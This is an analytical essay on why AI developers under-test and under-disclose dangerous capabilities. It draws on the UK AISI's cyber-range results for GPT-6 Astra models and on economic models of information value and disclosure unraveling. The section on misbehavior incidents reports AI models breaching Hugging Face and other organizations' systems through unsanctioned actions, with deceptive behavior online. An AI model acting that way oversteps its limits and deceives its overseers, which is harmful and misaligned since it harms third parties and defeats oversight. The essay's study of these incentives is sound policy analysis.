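# Private and social incentives to investigate and disclose dangerous AI capabilities

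## Dangerous-capability findings and who can use them

A dangerous capability is an ability of an AI model that could enable large-scale harm, such as breaking into secured networks or helping to make a biological weapon. The companies that develop the most advanced models look for such abilities before release, as do a few governments. Each company largely decides for itself how hard to look and whom to tell about the results. Economists have long studied similar choices in other markets, where a seller knows, or could find out, something unwelcome about its own product. With AI models, much of the benefit of finding out goes to outsiders. A hospital that learns early about a new kind of cyberattack can protect its systems, but the developer pays for the test and may have to delay its product if the result is alarming.

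A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether, and how strongly, a model has a dangerous ability. A finding is what the developer or tester learns from the evaluation, whether reassuring or alarming. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023), written by researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and institutes, set out an early plan for this kind of testing. It named nine abilities to test for, including cyber-offense, weapons acquisition, deception and building new AI systems. It recommended using the results to inform decisions about whether to train a model, whether and how to release it, how tightly to secure it, and what to report to people outside the company.

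### From a threat to a score

On December 1, 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organization inside the British government, published an evaluation of three OpenAI models. AISI chose to study the threat of a model attacking a company network on its own. According to the abstract of *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the institute wanted to see whether a model could find and exploit a way through a network that experts had reviewed for security and in which nobody had planted a weak route.

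A tester cannot try this on a real company, so AISI uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model must work through from a starting point to a goal. An earlier range, The Last Ones, imitated a small, weakly defended company. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range so far, imitates a firm that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months on it. The security company SpecterOps helped build it, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK government's cyber-defense agency, reviewed the design, as Constantin reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

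Each model received a single objective and administrative control of the research part of the network, with no further help. The table gives the results, with median times and costs from Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
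| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |

An infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra. The "five hours" in the headlines refers to GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which cost about $50. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

Several conditions made the task easier than a real attack. The network had automated protection but no security staff watching it, so the runs could not show whether a model would escape notice. AISI had turned off one set of Windows protections, which worked badly inside the simulation, and the machines lacked the latest patches. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* quotes an explanation that a misconfiguration also gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had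 intended, though no login credentials. The runs are therefore strong evidence of what the models can do from a foothold inside a network, and weaker evidence that they could gain the foothold. AISI plans to test the two separately. It is harder to say whether the network's small size and lack of cloud systems and real users made the task easier, because they left the models less to search but also fewer ways in.

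### Elicitation and safeguards

A score also depends on elicitation, the effort a tester puts into drawing out a model's full ability. This includes the computing budget, the software tools around the model, the wording of the instructions and the number of attempts. The computing budget alone can matter a lot. In its April tests, AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. Mythos Preview was still improving at that limit, and AISI expected further gains beyond it. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 73.1 million tokens.

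Weak elicitation makes a model look less capable than it is, so failures are harder to interpret than successes. GPT-6.2 Astra solved the task in all twelve runs, which shows that it can do it under those conditions. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures might reflect the model's limits or weak elicitation. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes AISI's caution that the older model might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting. AISI calls even the successes "a floor, not a ceiling", as quoted in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

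Findings also depend on who does the testing and which targets they choose. Irregular, a security company, also tested GPT-6 Astra and found that it could consistently find and exploit serious flaws across a range of targets. But Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the attacks failed against fully hardened targets. The same model then solved AISI's hardened range in every run it finished. The results are compatible, since the targets differed and AISI's setup error helped the model. Still, someone who saw only Irregular's result would have thought the model less dangerous than someone who saw only AISI's.

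AISI ran all of these tests with the models' cyber safeguards off. Safeguards keep users from getting at an ability by training the model to refuse, filtering what goes in and out, and monitoring accounts. NIST, the US standards agency, explained in its comparison of American models with Kimi K3, a Chinese one, that testers disable safeguards because refusals would otherwise hide how much a model can do. A test with safeguards on measures how much of the ability a user can reach. OpenAI ran tests of that kind with jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a refusal, and reported that Astra refused 91.5% of the requests, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

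Deciding whether to release a model requires a measure of how dangerous it would be if its safeguards failed or someone stole it, and some idea of how often one layer of those safeguards fails. In OpenAI's test, roughly one request in twelve got past the model's refusals, so the monitoring would have to catch it.

### Thresholds and the decision to release

Developers judge such results against a safety framework, a published policy that sets capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which stronger safeguards are required. The top level in OpenAI's policy, the Preparedness Framework, is Critical. A model reaches that level in cybersecurity if it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems and turn them into working attacks, with no human involved. It also reaches that level if it can devise a new attack and carry it out from start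 to finish against hardened targets, given only a broad goal.

OpenAI had placed GPT-5.6 Sol one level lower, at High. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, it wrote that it could not rule out Critical. In the system card for the GPT-6.2 models (its published report on their testing and safeguards), dated November 17, it said that both met the threshold. AISI thought its results supported the Critical rating, mainly under the second criterion. That seems right, although calling a network "hardened" takes some judgment when no one is defending it and the attacker has a head start.

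OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra despite the rating, with tighter limits on high-risk cybersecurity help and extra vetting for anyone who wanted more help than those limits allowed. It reserved a more permissive version for approved security users, under continued monitoring. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra first to a limited set of organizations, with general access for paying users planned to follow within days. It also described stricter refusal rules for users it had flagged as potentially high risk.

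Testing and disclosure can happen quickly. AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra from November 10 to 13, and the system card came out four days later. Shevlane and colleagues had already suggested that standards or regulation could set a minimum period for testing before release.

### What each recipient can do with a finding

The developer has the most ways to respond to a finding and is the only recipient that can change the model itself. It can study why the ability emerged, change its training methods, train a smaller model, delay the release, restrict who gets access or guard the model's files more closely. Shevlane and colleagues list most of these options, several of which cost the developer money or take time.

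Rival developers with similar models get a warning about their own. If one company's model can cross a hardened network for $168, a close competitor has reason to run a similar test and prepare safeguards before launch. The competitor also learns that the capability is within reach, which may lead it to race as easily as to be cautious. AISI intends to test other companies' models on Zero Energy. It has already done the five months of building, so testing each further model mainly means paying for the runs and staff time.

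Governments can brief the operators of essential services, press for safeguards or legislate. The UK prime minister, Andy Burnham, had the Zero Energy findings before he spoke about AI on November 30, the day before they were published, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. He called the moment a "tipping point" and promised to put AI at the top of the agenda when the UK takes over the G20 presidency. It is hard to say how much the findings shaped the speech.

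Findings about dangerous capabilities mainly give network defenders more time. In NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), a companion to AISI's results, deputy chief technology officer Peter Haigh advised defenders to take unnecessary systems off the internet, fix flaws within hours instead of days, rehearse their response to an attack, and treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. He warned against taking AISI's results as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organization, but thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks unaided. Haigh conceded that only the urgency of his advice was new, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*. A security team that already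 had a list of repairs could use the finding to decide which to make this month.

The deadline comes from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and whose safeguards users can remove. Haigh cited AISI reporting that these models trail the leading ones by four to six months, and expected abilities like Astra's to be openly available during 2027. That forecast is uncertain. AISI had put the lag at six to ten months in 2025, and when it reported a shorter one, it cautioned that the figure did not predict whether open models would match the most recent jumps in capability.

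Customers can use a finding to decide how much to trust a model. A company that runs the model as an agent on its own systems might restrict what the agent can access. A security firm might consider the same capability useful and apply for the version with fewer restrictions, so an alarming finding can bring the developer some business.

Attackers learn from a publication which model is worth using and roughly what a run costs. They would still have to get around safeguards and monitoring, gain initial access, and avoid or outpace any security team. How much the publication helps them depends largely on how much of the method it contains.

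### Misbehavior incidents

In the Zero Energy runs, the models followed AISI's instructions on a closed network with no internet access. A capability finding like this shows what a model can do, and is different from a misbehavior incident, in which a model does something unasked. ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* describes two such incidents. In one, a combination of OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and reached its production database. In the other, four versions of Anthropic's Claude breached other organizations' systems. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, said that incidents during evaluations had involved "unsanctioned actions" and, in some cases, deceptive behavior on the open internet.

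Shevlane and colleagues make a related distinction between tests of capability and tests of alignment, which measure a model's propensity to use its abilities harmfully. Harmful behavior can also be evidence of capability, since a model that has broken into a real database must be able to do so. But passing a hacking test on request shows nothing about what the model does when nobody asks.

Incidents and findings also differ in who else knows about them. An incident often has a victim, who may notice the intrusion and go public. A finding from an internal test may exist only in the developer's files, and outsiders have no event to ask about. This makes it much easier for a developer to keep a finding quiet, or to avoid producing one.

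### Looking and telling

Every finding that reaches the public depends on a decision to look and a decision to disclose. For Zero Energy, AISI largely made both once it had access to the models. It chose the range, set the budget and published the result. When a developer tests its own model in private, it makes both decisions itself. It can look with a small budget or a large one, and it can tell its own staff, a government institute or everybody. The decisions also affect each other, because a company that expects to have to disclose whatever it finds may prefer not to look.

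A developer's choice depends on the private value of the finding, which is the gain the developer can expect from learning the result, before subtracting the cost of the test. The gain might come from a better-placed safeguard, an avoided lawsuit, or a reassuring result that permits a faster release. The social value is the expected gain to everyone, including the developer, from someone learning the finding and using it, again before subtracting the cost of the test. Both values come from decisions that the finding could change, so a finding is worth very little if everyone would have acted the same way without it.

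By that measure, the Zero Energy result was probably worth more to other people than to OpenAI. The company had already said it could not rule out Critical for GPT-6 Astra. AISI's runs may have made the later rating more certain, but they probably did not change OpenAI's plans much. A British firm still working from a 2025 risk analysis had far more to learn from the runs, and it paid OpenAI nothing for the information.

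## What a test is worth to the developer and to society

A rough calculation can show how far apart the private and social values of a finding may lie. The value of a test is the difference it makes to the expected outcome, which is the average of everything that might happen, weighted by probability:

value of a test = expected outcome with the test − expected outcome without it

As Hirshleifer wrote in *The Private and Social Value of Information* (1971), "Information is of value only if it can affect action." The person who acts on a test result need not be the one who ran the test. A developer could add a safeguard, a regulator could order one, or a hospital's security team could disconnect an old server.

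Knowing a test's result may leave a developer worse off, because courts, customers and regulators can react to what the developer knows. If nobody else reacted, the test would never be worth less than zero, because the developer could ignore the result.

### A $10 billion example

The numbers here are invented. A developer has a new model with a 10% chance of being dangerous. If it is, releasing it without safeguards will cause $10 billion of harm. Safeguards cost the developer $100 million and prevent all of the harm. A perfect test is available. The developer would bear 5% of any harm, through lawsuits, lost customers and damage to its own business.

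Without the test, the developer releases the model without safeguards, because safeguards would cost it $100 million and its expected loss without them is $50 million (a 10% chance of bearing its $500 million share of the harm).

With the test, the developer gets good news nine times out of ten and safely releases the model as it is. One time in ten, it learns that it faces a $500 million loss, so it spends $100 million on safeguards. The test lowers its expected cost from $50 million to $10 million, and so is worth $40 million to the developer.

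Without the test, society's expected loss is much larger, 10% of $10 billion, or $1 billion. The test reduces this to the same $10 million, so it is worth $990 million to society. If the test cost $50 million, the developer would not pay for it, even though society's net gain would be $940 million.

Now suppose the developer bears only 0.5% of the harm. Even if it knows the model is dangerous, it stands to lose only $50 million, less than the safeguards cost. It would release the model without safeguards whatever the test showed, so the test is worth nothing to the developer. Society gains nothing either, unless the finding reaches someone who can require safeguards.

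| Case | After a bad result | Value to developer | Value to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer bears 5% | Developer adds safeguards | $40 million | $990 million |
| Developer bears 0.5% and keeps the finding | Nobody adds safeguards | $0 | $0 |
| Developer bears 0.5% and a regulator learns the finding | Regulator requires safeguards | −$5 million | $990 million |

The developer loses in the last case because it must sometimes spend $100 million to avoid a $50 million loss of its own.

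With these numbers, a bad result changes the developer's decision only if the developer bears more than 1% of the harm. Above 1%, the test's value to the developer rises with its share of the harm until that share reaches 10%. Above 10%, including under full liability, the developer would add safeguards even without testing. The test would then be worth $90 million both to the developer and to society, because it would show when the safeguards were unnecessary.

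The $990 million also depends on what would happen without a test. If a government could order safeguards for every such model, it would cut the expected loss from $1 billion to $100 million without any testing. Testing would add the remaining $90 million. Most of the test's value in the first case therefore comes from getting a reluctant developer to act. Real regulators would often struggle to impose a $100 million cost on a model that is probably harmless, so they may need the test's finding before they can order safeguards.

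The same gap affects how thoroughly a developer tests. Suppose weak elicitation means the test catches only 80% of dangerous models. The test is then worth $32 million to the developer that bears 5% of the harm, and $792 million to society. Better elicitation that caught the remaining 20% would be worth another $8 million to the developer and $198 million to society. If that extra work cost $10 million, the developer would run only the weaker test.

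*Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) also treats testing as an investment in information, in this case an estimated lower bound on what the most advanced models can do. It describes the value of information about future dangerous capabilities as large and investment in testing as very small by comparison. The paper makes this comparison to introduce a theoretical model, so it is weaker evidence of under-testing than a count of spending would be.

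### Harm to outsiders

The share of the harm that a developer bears depends on its customers, the courts and regulators. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, asked in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) whether pressure from these groups was strong enough to make AI companies invest properly in safety, including testing. They thought the pressure existed but was probably weaker than in most industries.

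Customers can punish an unsafe product by refusing to buy it or by paying less, but only if they know it is unsafe. Askell and colleagues doubted that they would know. Few buyers can inspect a complex model, just as few can evaluate the software in an aircraft. Waiting for accidents is a poor way to learn about a product whose first serious accident might be catastrophic.

Even well-informed customers care mainly about harm to themselves. Askell and colleagues give the example of a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagens over a possible brake fault, which could have hurt pedestrians as well as the people in the cars. With a dangerous AI capability, nearly all the victims might be people who, like the pedestrians, weren't using the product. For example, a hospital can lose its records to an attacker who uses a model the hospital has never bought.

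A developer may invest too little in safety even when the people at risk are its customers. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, modeled a company that supplies an AI model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies whose chatbots might give bad legal advice. The businesses bear the cost of accidents, so they will pay more for a safer model. But they bargain over the price and keep some of the benefit, so the supplier may spend too little on safety. Competition, by contrast, pushes the businesses to spend more on safety than would maximize the industry's profits. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, similarly expected information about product risks to be worth less to a firm than to society in most cases, though they found exceptions. Tsoy's model leaves out catastrophic risks. If the victims are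 not involved in the sale, neither the buyer nor the seller is paying to protect them, so the shortfall should be larger.

Courts can make up some of the difference by ordering the developer to pay for the harm. This works badly if the harm is spread thinly, appears late or is hard to trace. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists these conditions among the reasons companies invest too little in safety. The harm may also exceed what a company can pay. A firm with $500 million in assets bears at most 5% of a $10 billion loss, even if a court holds it liable for the full amount.

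Askell and colleagues pointed out that regulators need detailed technical knowledge to set good rules, and that companies can move to another country to avoid strict ones. Little regulation was aimed at AI when they wrote, so this part of their assessment is the most out of date.

They also assume that companies care only about profit, which they call implausible but adopt as a kind of worst case. Staff and managers often care about harm to other people. A disaster that affected much of the population would also hurt the developer's customers, so the company would have some selfish reason to prevent it.

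If this argument is right, developers will run too few tests for abilities that hurt strangers in ways that are hard to trace, such as help with making a biological weapon or breaking into other people's networks. They will come closer to running enough tests for failures that paying customers notice, because an AI agent that deletes a client's files will lose its developer a contract.

### Lessons for rivals

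Suppose a second company has a nearly identical model and would also bear 5% of the harm. If it learns what the first company found, it can protect its own model without running a test. That is worth another $990 million to society and $40 million to the second company. The first company gets none of this value unless it can charge for the result. If the test cost $50 million, neither company would pay for it alone, although it would be worth $80 million to them together.

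Economists had long explained underinvestment in research in much the same way, noting that a discoverer can rarely collect from everyone who benefits. Hirshleifer added that a seller of information may struggle to prove that they have it, since anyone can claim to.

Sharing results can also hurt the developer. Shevlane and colleagues warned that results on dangerous abilities often track a model's overall ability, so competitors may discover that they are behind and cut back on safety to catch up. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, observed that testers often have to make a model more capable at the task they are testing, for instance by building tools that let it browse the internet. What they learn may help the company build better products, which gives it a reason to do the work and another reason to keep the methods private.

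Tests that everyone could reuse are the most likely to be missing for this reason. A realistic simulated network or a good way to check whether a model is underperforming would help every developer, but one company would pay to build it. A government institute, rather than a developer, built Zero Energy. Developers have more reason to pay for tests tied closely to their own product, or for elicitation work that also improves the model.

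### The cost of delay

Testing can delay a release, and a bad result can delay it further. In the example, suppose the test takes three weeks and each week of delay costs the developer $15 million in profits that go to a competitor. The delay costs $45 million, so a developer that values the result at $40 million will skip the test even if the test itself is free. Much of that $45 million is not a loss to society, because the competitor earns it. Customers who wanted the delayed model also lose something, but their loss would have to be very large to outweigh $990 million.

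Askell and colleagues explain how this can turn into a race. The first company to market may win customers who find it hard to switch later, and may get first pick of scarce researchers and data. If one company speeds up by cutting safety work, its rivals can expect to fall behind, which gives them a reason to cut theirs too. They may all end up in roughly the positions they started from, but with riskier products. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a similar problem between countries, which may hesitate to adopt safety measures that slow development if they think others will not.

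The size of this effect depends on how much being first is worth. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that latecomers can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and that some studies find this to be the stronger advantage. They also argue that drug companies, which gain a great deal from speed, do not race to the bottom on safety because regulation, liability and market pressure make them bear more of the cost of failure. This suggests that competition does the most damage where developers bear little of the harm. The developer in the example would accept the three-week delay if it bore 10% of the harm, because the test would then be worth $90 million to it.

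Competition can also reduce the benefit of one company's caution. If a rival releases an equally dangerous model the next month, safeguards on the first model mostly delay the harm, unless the rival learns of the finding and acts on it too.

This pressure affects slow tests most, especially those that have to wait for the finished model. Slow tests include long runs by AI agents, repeated attempts at elicitation, and studies that follow human users for weeks. The pressure should have much less effect on automated tests that a company can run during training. A test that already exists need not cause a long delay. AISI, for example, needed only four days with GPT-6.2 Astra.

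### When private incentives are too strong

None of these arguments explains why developers test for hacking and weapons-related abilities as much as they do, or why they publish alarming results. Conscience or fear of regulation may be part of the reason. There is also an old argument that people can have too much incentive to acquire information.

Hirshleifer imagined a community in which everyone has the same claims on a future supply of corn. Each person will get 200 units in one possible future, which has a 60% chance, and 80 in the other. Someone who secretly learns that the first future is coming can sell his claims on the second, which only he knows are worthless, and use the proceeds to raise his supply from 200 units to 333. If everyone learns the same thing before trading, prices adjust at once and each person still ends up with 200. The secret benefits him only at his neighbors'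 expense, so the community as a whole should pay nothing for it.

The result changes if people can also choose what to produce. Public information then has value to society, because people can invest in the crop that will succeed. But private gains can still motivate too much research. Hirshleifer gives the example of a horse race that costs $100 to run, when knowing which horse is fastest is worth $5 to society. If several owners each expect to win $90 by betting on their own horse, they will willingly share the cost of the race. He concluded that with production there "may or may not" be too much investment in information.

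Dangerous-capability findings are closer to the case with production, because people can respond by fixing networks and adding safeguards. But some of the gains from testing could be transfers between investors. An investment fund that learned early about a new hacking ability could buy shares in security companies and profit at the expense of whoever sold them. We should therefore expect too many tests that reveal which company is ahead shortly before the market finds out. Hirshleifer pointed out that such speculation has a benefit, because traders who have placed their bets want the news to spread. The fund would then have a reason to publish, and network defenders might hear about the ability sooner.

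A seller's private information can create a similar problem. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, found that sellers have too much incentive to investigate before selling if they may keep quiet about what they learn. Bar-Gill and Porat (2017), in *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law*, give the example of a homeowner who could hire a surveyor to look for underground water.

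Suppose the house is worth $500,000 if dry and $300,000 if wet, the two are equally likely, and nobody can do anything about the water. Buyers who assume that no one has checked will pay $400,000. An owner who secretly checks can show them a good report and get $500,000, or hide a bad one and still get $400,000. On average, the owner gains $50,000 from the survey, all of it at the buyer's expense. The survey has no social value because it changes only the price.

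For AI models, the closest equivalent is a test that the developer expects to pass and plans to show to customers. Shavell's argument implies that developers will run too many of these tests. Delaney and colleagues add that companies may prefer to design their own evaluations, and could make them look rigorous while keeping them easy to pass. Such a test has some social value if it stops customers from avoiding a safe model, but it will rarely lead anyone to add a safeguard.

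Shavell assumed that the seller and buyer start out equally informed. Bar-Gill and Porat assumed that the seller already has a suspicion, which seems closer to an AI developer's position. They considered a house where any water would require repairs and the law requires owners to disclose any survey. Owners who expect good news survey too often, to distinguish themselves, and owners who expect bad news survey too little, so that buyers can't tell them apart. By analogy, developers would spend too much on testing models that are probably harmless and too little on testing models they have reason to worry about.

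In Bar-Gill and Porat's basic model, the buyer makes the repairs, so a result that the seller hides is useless. An AI developer, by contrast, can install safeguards itself, so a secret finding may still do some good. These models are also about how buyers and sellers divide their gains and do not include harm to third parties, so they do little to weaken the case that developers run too few tests for such harm.

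### Publicity

Alarming results can also be good for business. In *The AI Eval Political Economy*, an essay written around the time of OpenAI's o1 model, Leicht argues that striking findings attract media attention and support developers' claims of fast progress. People may infer that a model that can break into networks must be good at many other things. Developers can encourage this inference through the access they give testers and the results they feature in their system cards.

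Publicity could give the developer that bears 0.5% of the harm a reason to test after all. If a frightening result would certainly bring in $20 million of profit from new customers, the test is worth 10% of that, or $2 million, to the developer, even though it would still release the model without safeguards. The expected harm stays at $1 billion unless someone else reads the result and acts.

If Leicht is right, testers will produce too many dramatic demonstrations that a model can do something, and too few careful measurements of how often it would do so unprompted or how much harm would follow. Leicht suggests that a behavior makes nearly as good a headline if it appears 1% of the time as if it appears 50% of the time, so a tester gains little attention by measuring the rate more precisely. The coverage of Zero Energy fits this to some extent, since headlines used the fastest run instead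 of the median.

Leicht also complained that alarming results had no tangible effect on releases. That fits the recent record less well, since OpenAI tightened access to GPT-6.2 Astra when it rated the model Critical. But restrictions can be profitable. According to *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), a model of decisions about open-weight release, controlled access protects a developer's subscription revenue and its hold on users whether or not it makes anyone safer. Developers can also be too willing to release weights, if doing so wins them a wide following while other people bear the harm from misuse. A company that sells access may therefore welcome a finding that justifies keeping its model closed, while one that plans to publish its model's weights has more to lose from the same finding.

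Publication counts are a rough check on these predictions. Delaney and colleagues reviewed 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024, and classed nine as safety evaluations. The count leaves out unpublished work, which may include many of the tests that matter here. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,178 safety and reliability papers from companies and universities, and found that company research increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing before release. Only 4% of company papers dealt with high-stakes problems that arise when AI is in use, such as persuasion, misinformation or errors in medical and financial settings.

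Strauss and colleagues think companies have economic reasons not to study or publicize problems that could hurt sales. That is plausible, but the figure for universities was only 6%, and they have no such products to protect. Lack of access may explain part of the shortage, since developers hold nearly all the data on how people use their models.

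## Why developers can keep bad results quiet

A developer that finds a dangerous ability in its model may have to add safeguards, delay the release or answer questions from a government. Under voluntary disclosure, the developer is allowed to keep its findings to itself, and it may try to avoid some of these consequences by staying silent. But economists showed in 1981 that silence can be useless, because the audience will assume the worst. This argument, called unraveling, is correct if its assumptions hold, and much of the later theory concerns what happens when they don't.

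### The unraveling argument

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) describes a seller with a closed box of apples. The seller knows how many apples are inside and cannot lie, but can say nothing or something vague, such as "at least three." If the seller says nothing, a buyer can conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have earned more by saying so. By the same reasoning, "at least six" must mean exactly six. Buyers pay only for the lowest number that fits the seller's statement, so the seller does best by stating the true number.

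The same reasoning applies to harm. Suppose 100 developers have all tested their models, everyone knows this, and the expected harm from the models ranges evenly from 0 to 100, in arbitrary units. If all the developers kept quiet, the audience would assume each model's expected harm was the average, 50. Developers with results below 50 would look better by publishing them, so they do. The average among the rest is now 75, so the developers between 50 and 75 publish too. The average rises to 87.5, and the process continues until only the developer with the worst result is silent, and everyone can infer that result from the silence.

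In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) reached the same result for an interested party, such as a salesman or a regulated firm, that chooses which data to show a buyer or regulator. He called the audience's attitude "extreme skepticism."

This works only if the audience knows that the developer has the finding, can check what the developer publishes, and can draw the right conclusion from silence. Publishing must also be free. Neither competition nor a history between the two sides is needed, since Grossman's seller is a monopolist whom the buyers will never meet again. Grossman concluded that under these conditions a law requiring disclosure would add nothing, but told readers to treat this conclusion with "extreme caution" because disclosure often has a cost.

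An evaluation score is harder to check than a simple count because it depends on elicitation. An outsider who sees a low score may not know how hard the developer tried to draw out the capability. Grossman suggested that sellers who cannot prove their product's quality offer a warranty. Buyers would take anything less than full cover as a sign of poor quality. Warranties would work badly for catastrophic harm, because the damages may exceed what a firm can pay.

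### When nobody knows who has tested

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, dropped the assumption that investors know whether a manager has any news. If they cannot tell, a manager with bad news can pass for one with none. Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, developed the idea and found that managers then disclose only part of what they know. Milgrom's earlier model assumed that a buyer could verify the statement "I have reported everything I know," and he noted but did not explore the case where the buyer cannot.

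Now suppose that only a share t of the 100 developers have tested, and outsiders cannot tell which. Developers with dangerous models are as likely to have tested as the others. Let c be the harm that the audience expects from a silent developer. A developer that has tested will publish a result below c and hide a result above it.

The silent developers therefore include everyone who did not test, a share 1 − t with an average harm of 50. They also include the developers that are hiding results between c and 100. These make up a share t(1 − c/100), and their average harm is (100 + c)/2. If the audience reasons correctly, c is the average across all the silent developers:

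c = [50(1 − t) + t(1 − c/100)(100 + c)/2] / [(1 − t) + t(1 − c/100)]

This simplifies to tc² − 200c + 10,000 = 0. The solution between 0 and 100 is:

c = 100(1 − √(1 − t))/t

The table shows what this means for 100 developers, rounded to whole developers.

| Share tested | Cutoff c | Publish | Hide a bad result | Have not tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 58.6 | 29 | 21 | 50 |
| 75% | 66.7 | 50 | 25 | 25 |
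| 90% | 76.0 | 68 | 22 | 10 |
| 99% | 90.9 | 90 | 9 | 1 |

When half of developers have tested their models, one that knows its model's expected harm is 95 can stay silent, and the audience will assume an expected harm of 58.6. Polinsky and Shavell describe such firms as riding on the "coattails" of firms that do not know their own risk. This leaves untested developers worse off, because the audience also assumes 58.6 for their models, whose true average is 50.

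Jung and Kwon derived a condition for the cutoff that also covers cases where harm is not evenly spread. Gietzmann and Ostaszewski (2012), in *Why managers with low forecast precision select high disclosure intensity*, restate it in terms of a firm's value. In terms of harm, it becomes:

(1 − t) × (c − average harm) = t × average excess of harm over c

The average on the right counts any result below c as zero. The left side is the harm that the audience wrongly attributes to untested developers, and the right side is the harm that it fails to attribute to developers who hide their results. Untested developers therefore lose exactly as much as the hiding developers gain.

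Rare dangers can be especially easy to hide. In the earlier $10 billion example, a model had a 10% chance of being dangerous. If half of all developers have tested and those with good results publish them, a silent developer's model has an 18% chance of being dangerous. The audience should be more worried, but the model is still probably harmless. If 90% have tested, the chance rises to 53%.

In much of the AI industry, outsiders seem unable to tell which companies have tested their models for risks. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) found that only four of 13 companies both evaluated risks before release and reported the results at release. That count alone does not show whether the other nine skipped the tests or withheld the results.

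The leading developers have less cover of this kind, since everyone knows they test for hacking and weapons-related abilities. But outsiders may not know how many tests a company ran or how hard it tried. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) studies a similar problem in investment funds, whose managers can hide bad years by pretending the fund has a shorter trading record. An AI developer could report ten attempts at a task and leave out forty others. The paper notes a common finding of earlier models, that unraveling fails when the audience does not know how much evidence exists and the sender cannot prove there is no more.

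### Making testing universal or visible

Getting more developers to test increases disclosure, but slowly. When the tested share t rises from 50% to 90%, the cutoff rises from 58.6 to 76. The number of hidden results peaks at 25 when three-quarters have tested, but is nearly the same at 90% as at 50%, because the extra tests also produce more bad results to hide. The cutoff approaches 100 as t approaches 1, but even when 99 of 100 developers have tested, nine are hiding results, with some cover from the one that hasn't tested. A rule that gets nearly every developer to test would therefore still leave considerable room for developers to stay silent about the worst models.

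Making tests visible works faster. If the audience can see which developers have tested, those developers can no longer pass as untested by staying silent, and unraveling starts again even if only half have tested. The audience also stops penalizing untested developers and judges them at their true average of 50.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) discusses an agreement for outside review that could let the developer block publication of the findings but still require it to disclose the review's purpose and dates. If a company disclosed that it hosted a review of hacking abilities in March and no report followed, readers could infer that the findings were bad. That inference would be less certain than in the theory, because the company might have blocked the report to protect trade secrets. The dates also reveal little about how well the model's abilities were elicited. A developer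 that expects readers to make this inference may decline the review, a problem that is worse under compulsory disclosure.

Developers that have not tested would like to prove it to escape suspicion. Polinsky and Shavell assume that developers can't, because a private auditor cannot rule out a hidden file. They note that a government is better able to check, since it can compel testimony under oath and issue subpoenas backed by criminal penalties. A public register of tests would probably need similar powers behind it to be reliable.

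Outside news can also lead a developer to disclose a bad result. Jung and Kwon considered what happens when investors learn something bad on their own. A manager may then release information that is bad, but not as bad as investors now fear. In the example with half the developers tested, a developer with a result of 70 stays quiet. If an incident at another company led the audience to expect 80 from every silent developer, that developer would publish its 70, which would also reveal that it had been withholding the result. A government institute that publishes an alarming test of one model could similarly prompt companies with similar models to disclose their results.

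### Costs and inattentive audiences

Even if every developer has tested its models and everyone knows it, a developer may stay silent because disclosure can cause harm. For example, *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) notes that details about how a company uses models in its own work could expose its methods to competitors, or help attackers and misaligned models evade its safeguards.

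Suppose publishing a result is as bad for a developer as having the audience think its model 10 points more harmful. Developers with results below 80 will publish. A developer at 80 is indifferent, because the audience expects 90 from developers who say nothing, and publishing would lower that estimate by 10 points, which only offsets the burden of publishing. Developers above 80 stay silent because publishing would lower the estimate by less than 10 points.

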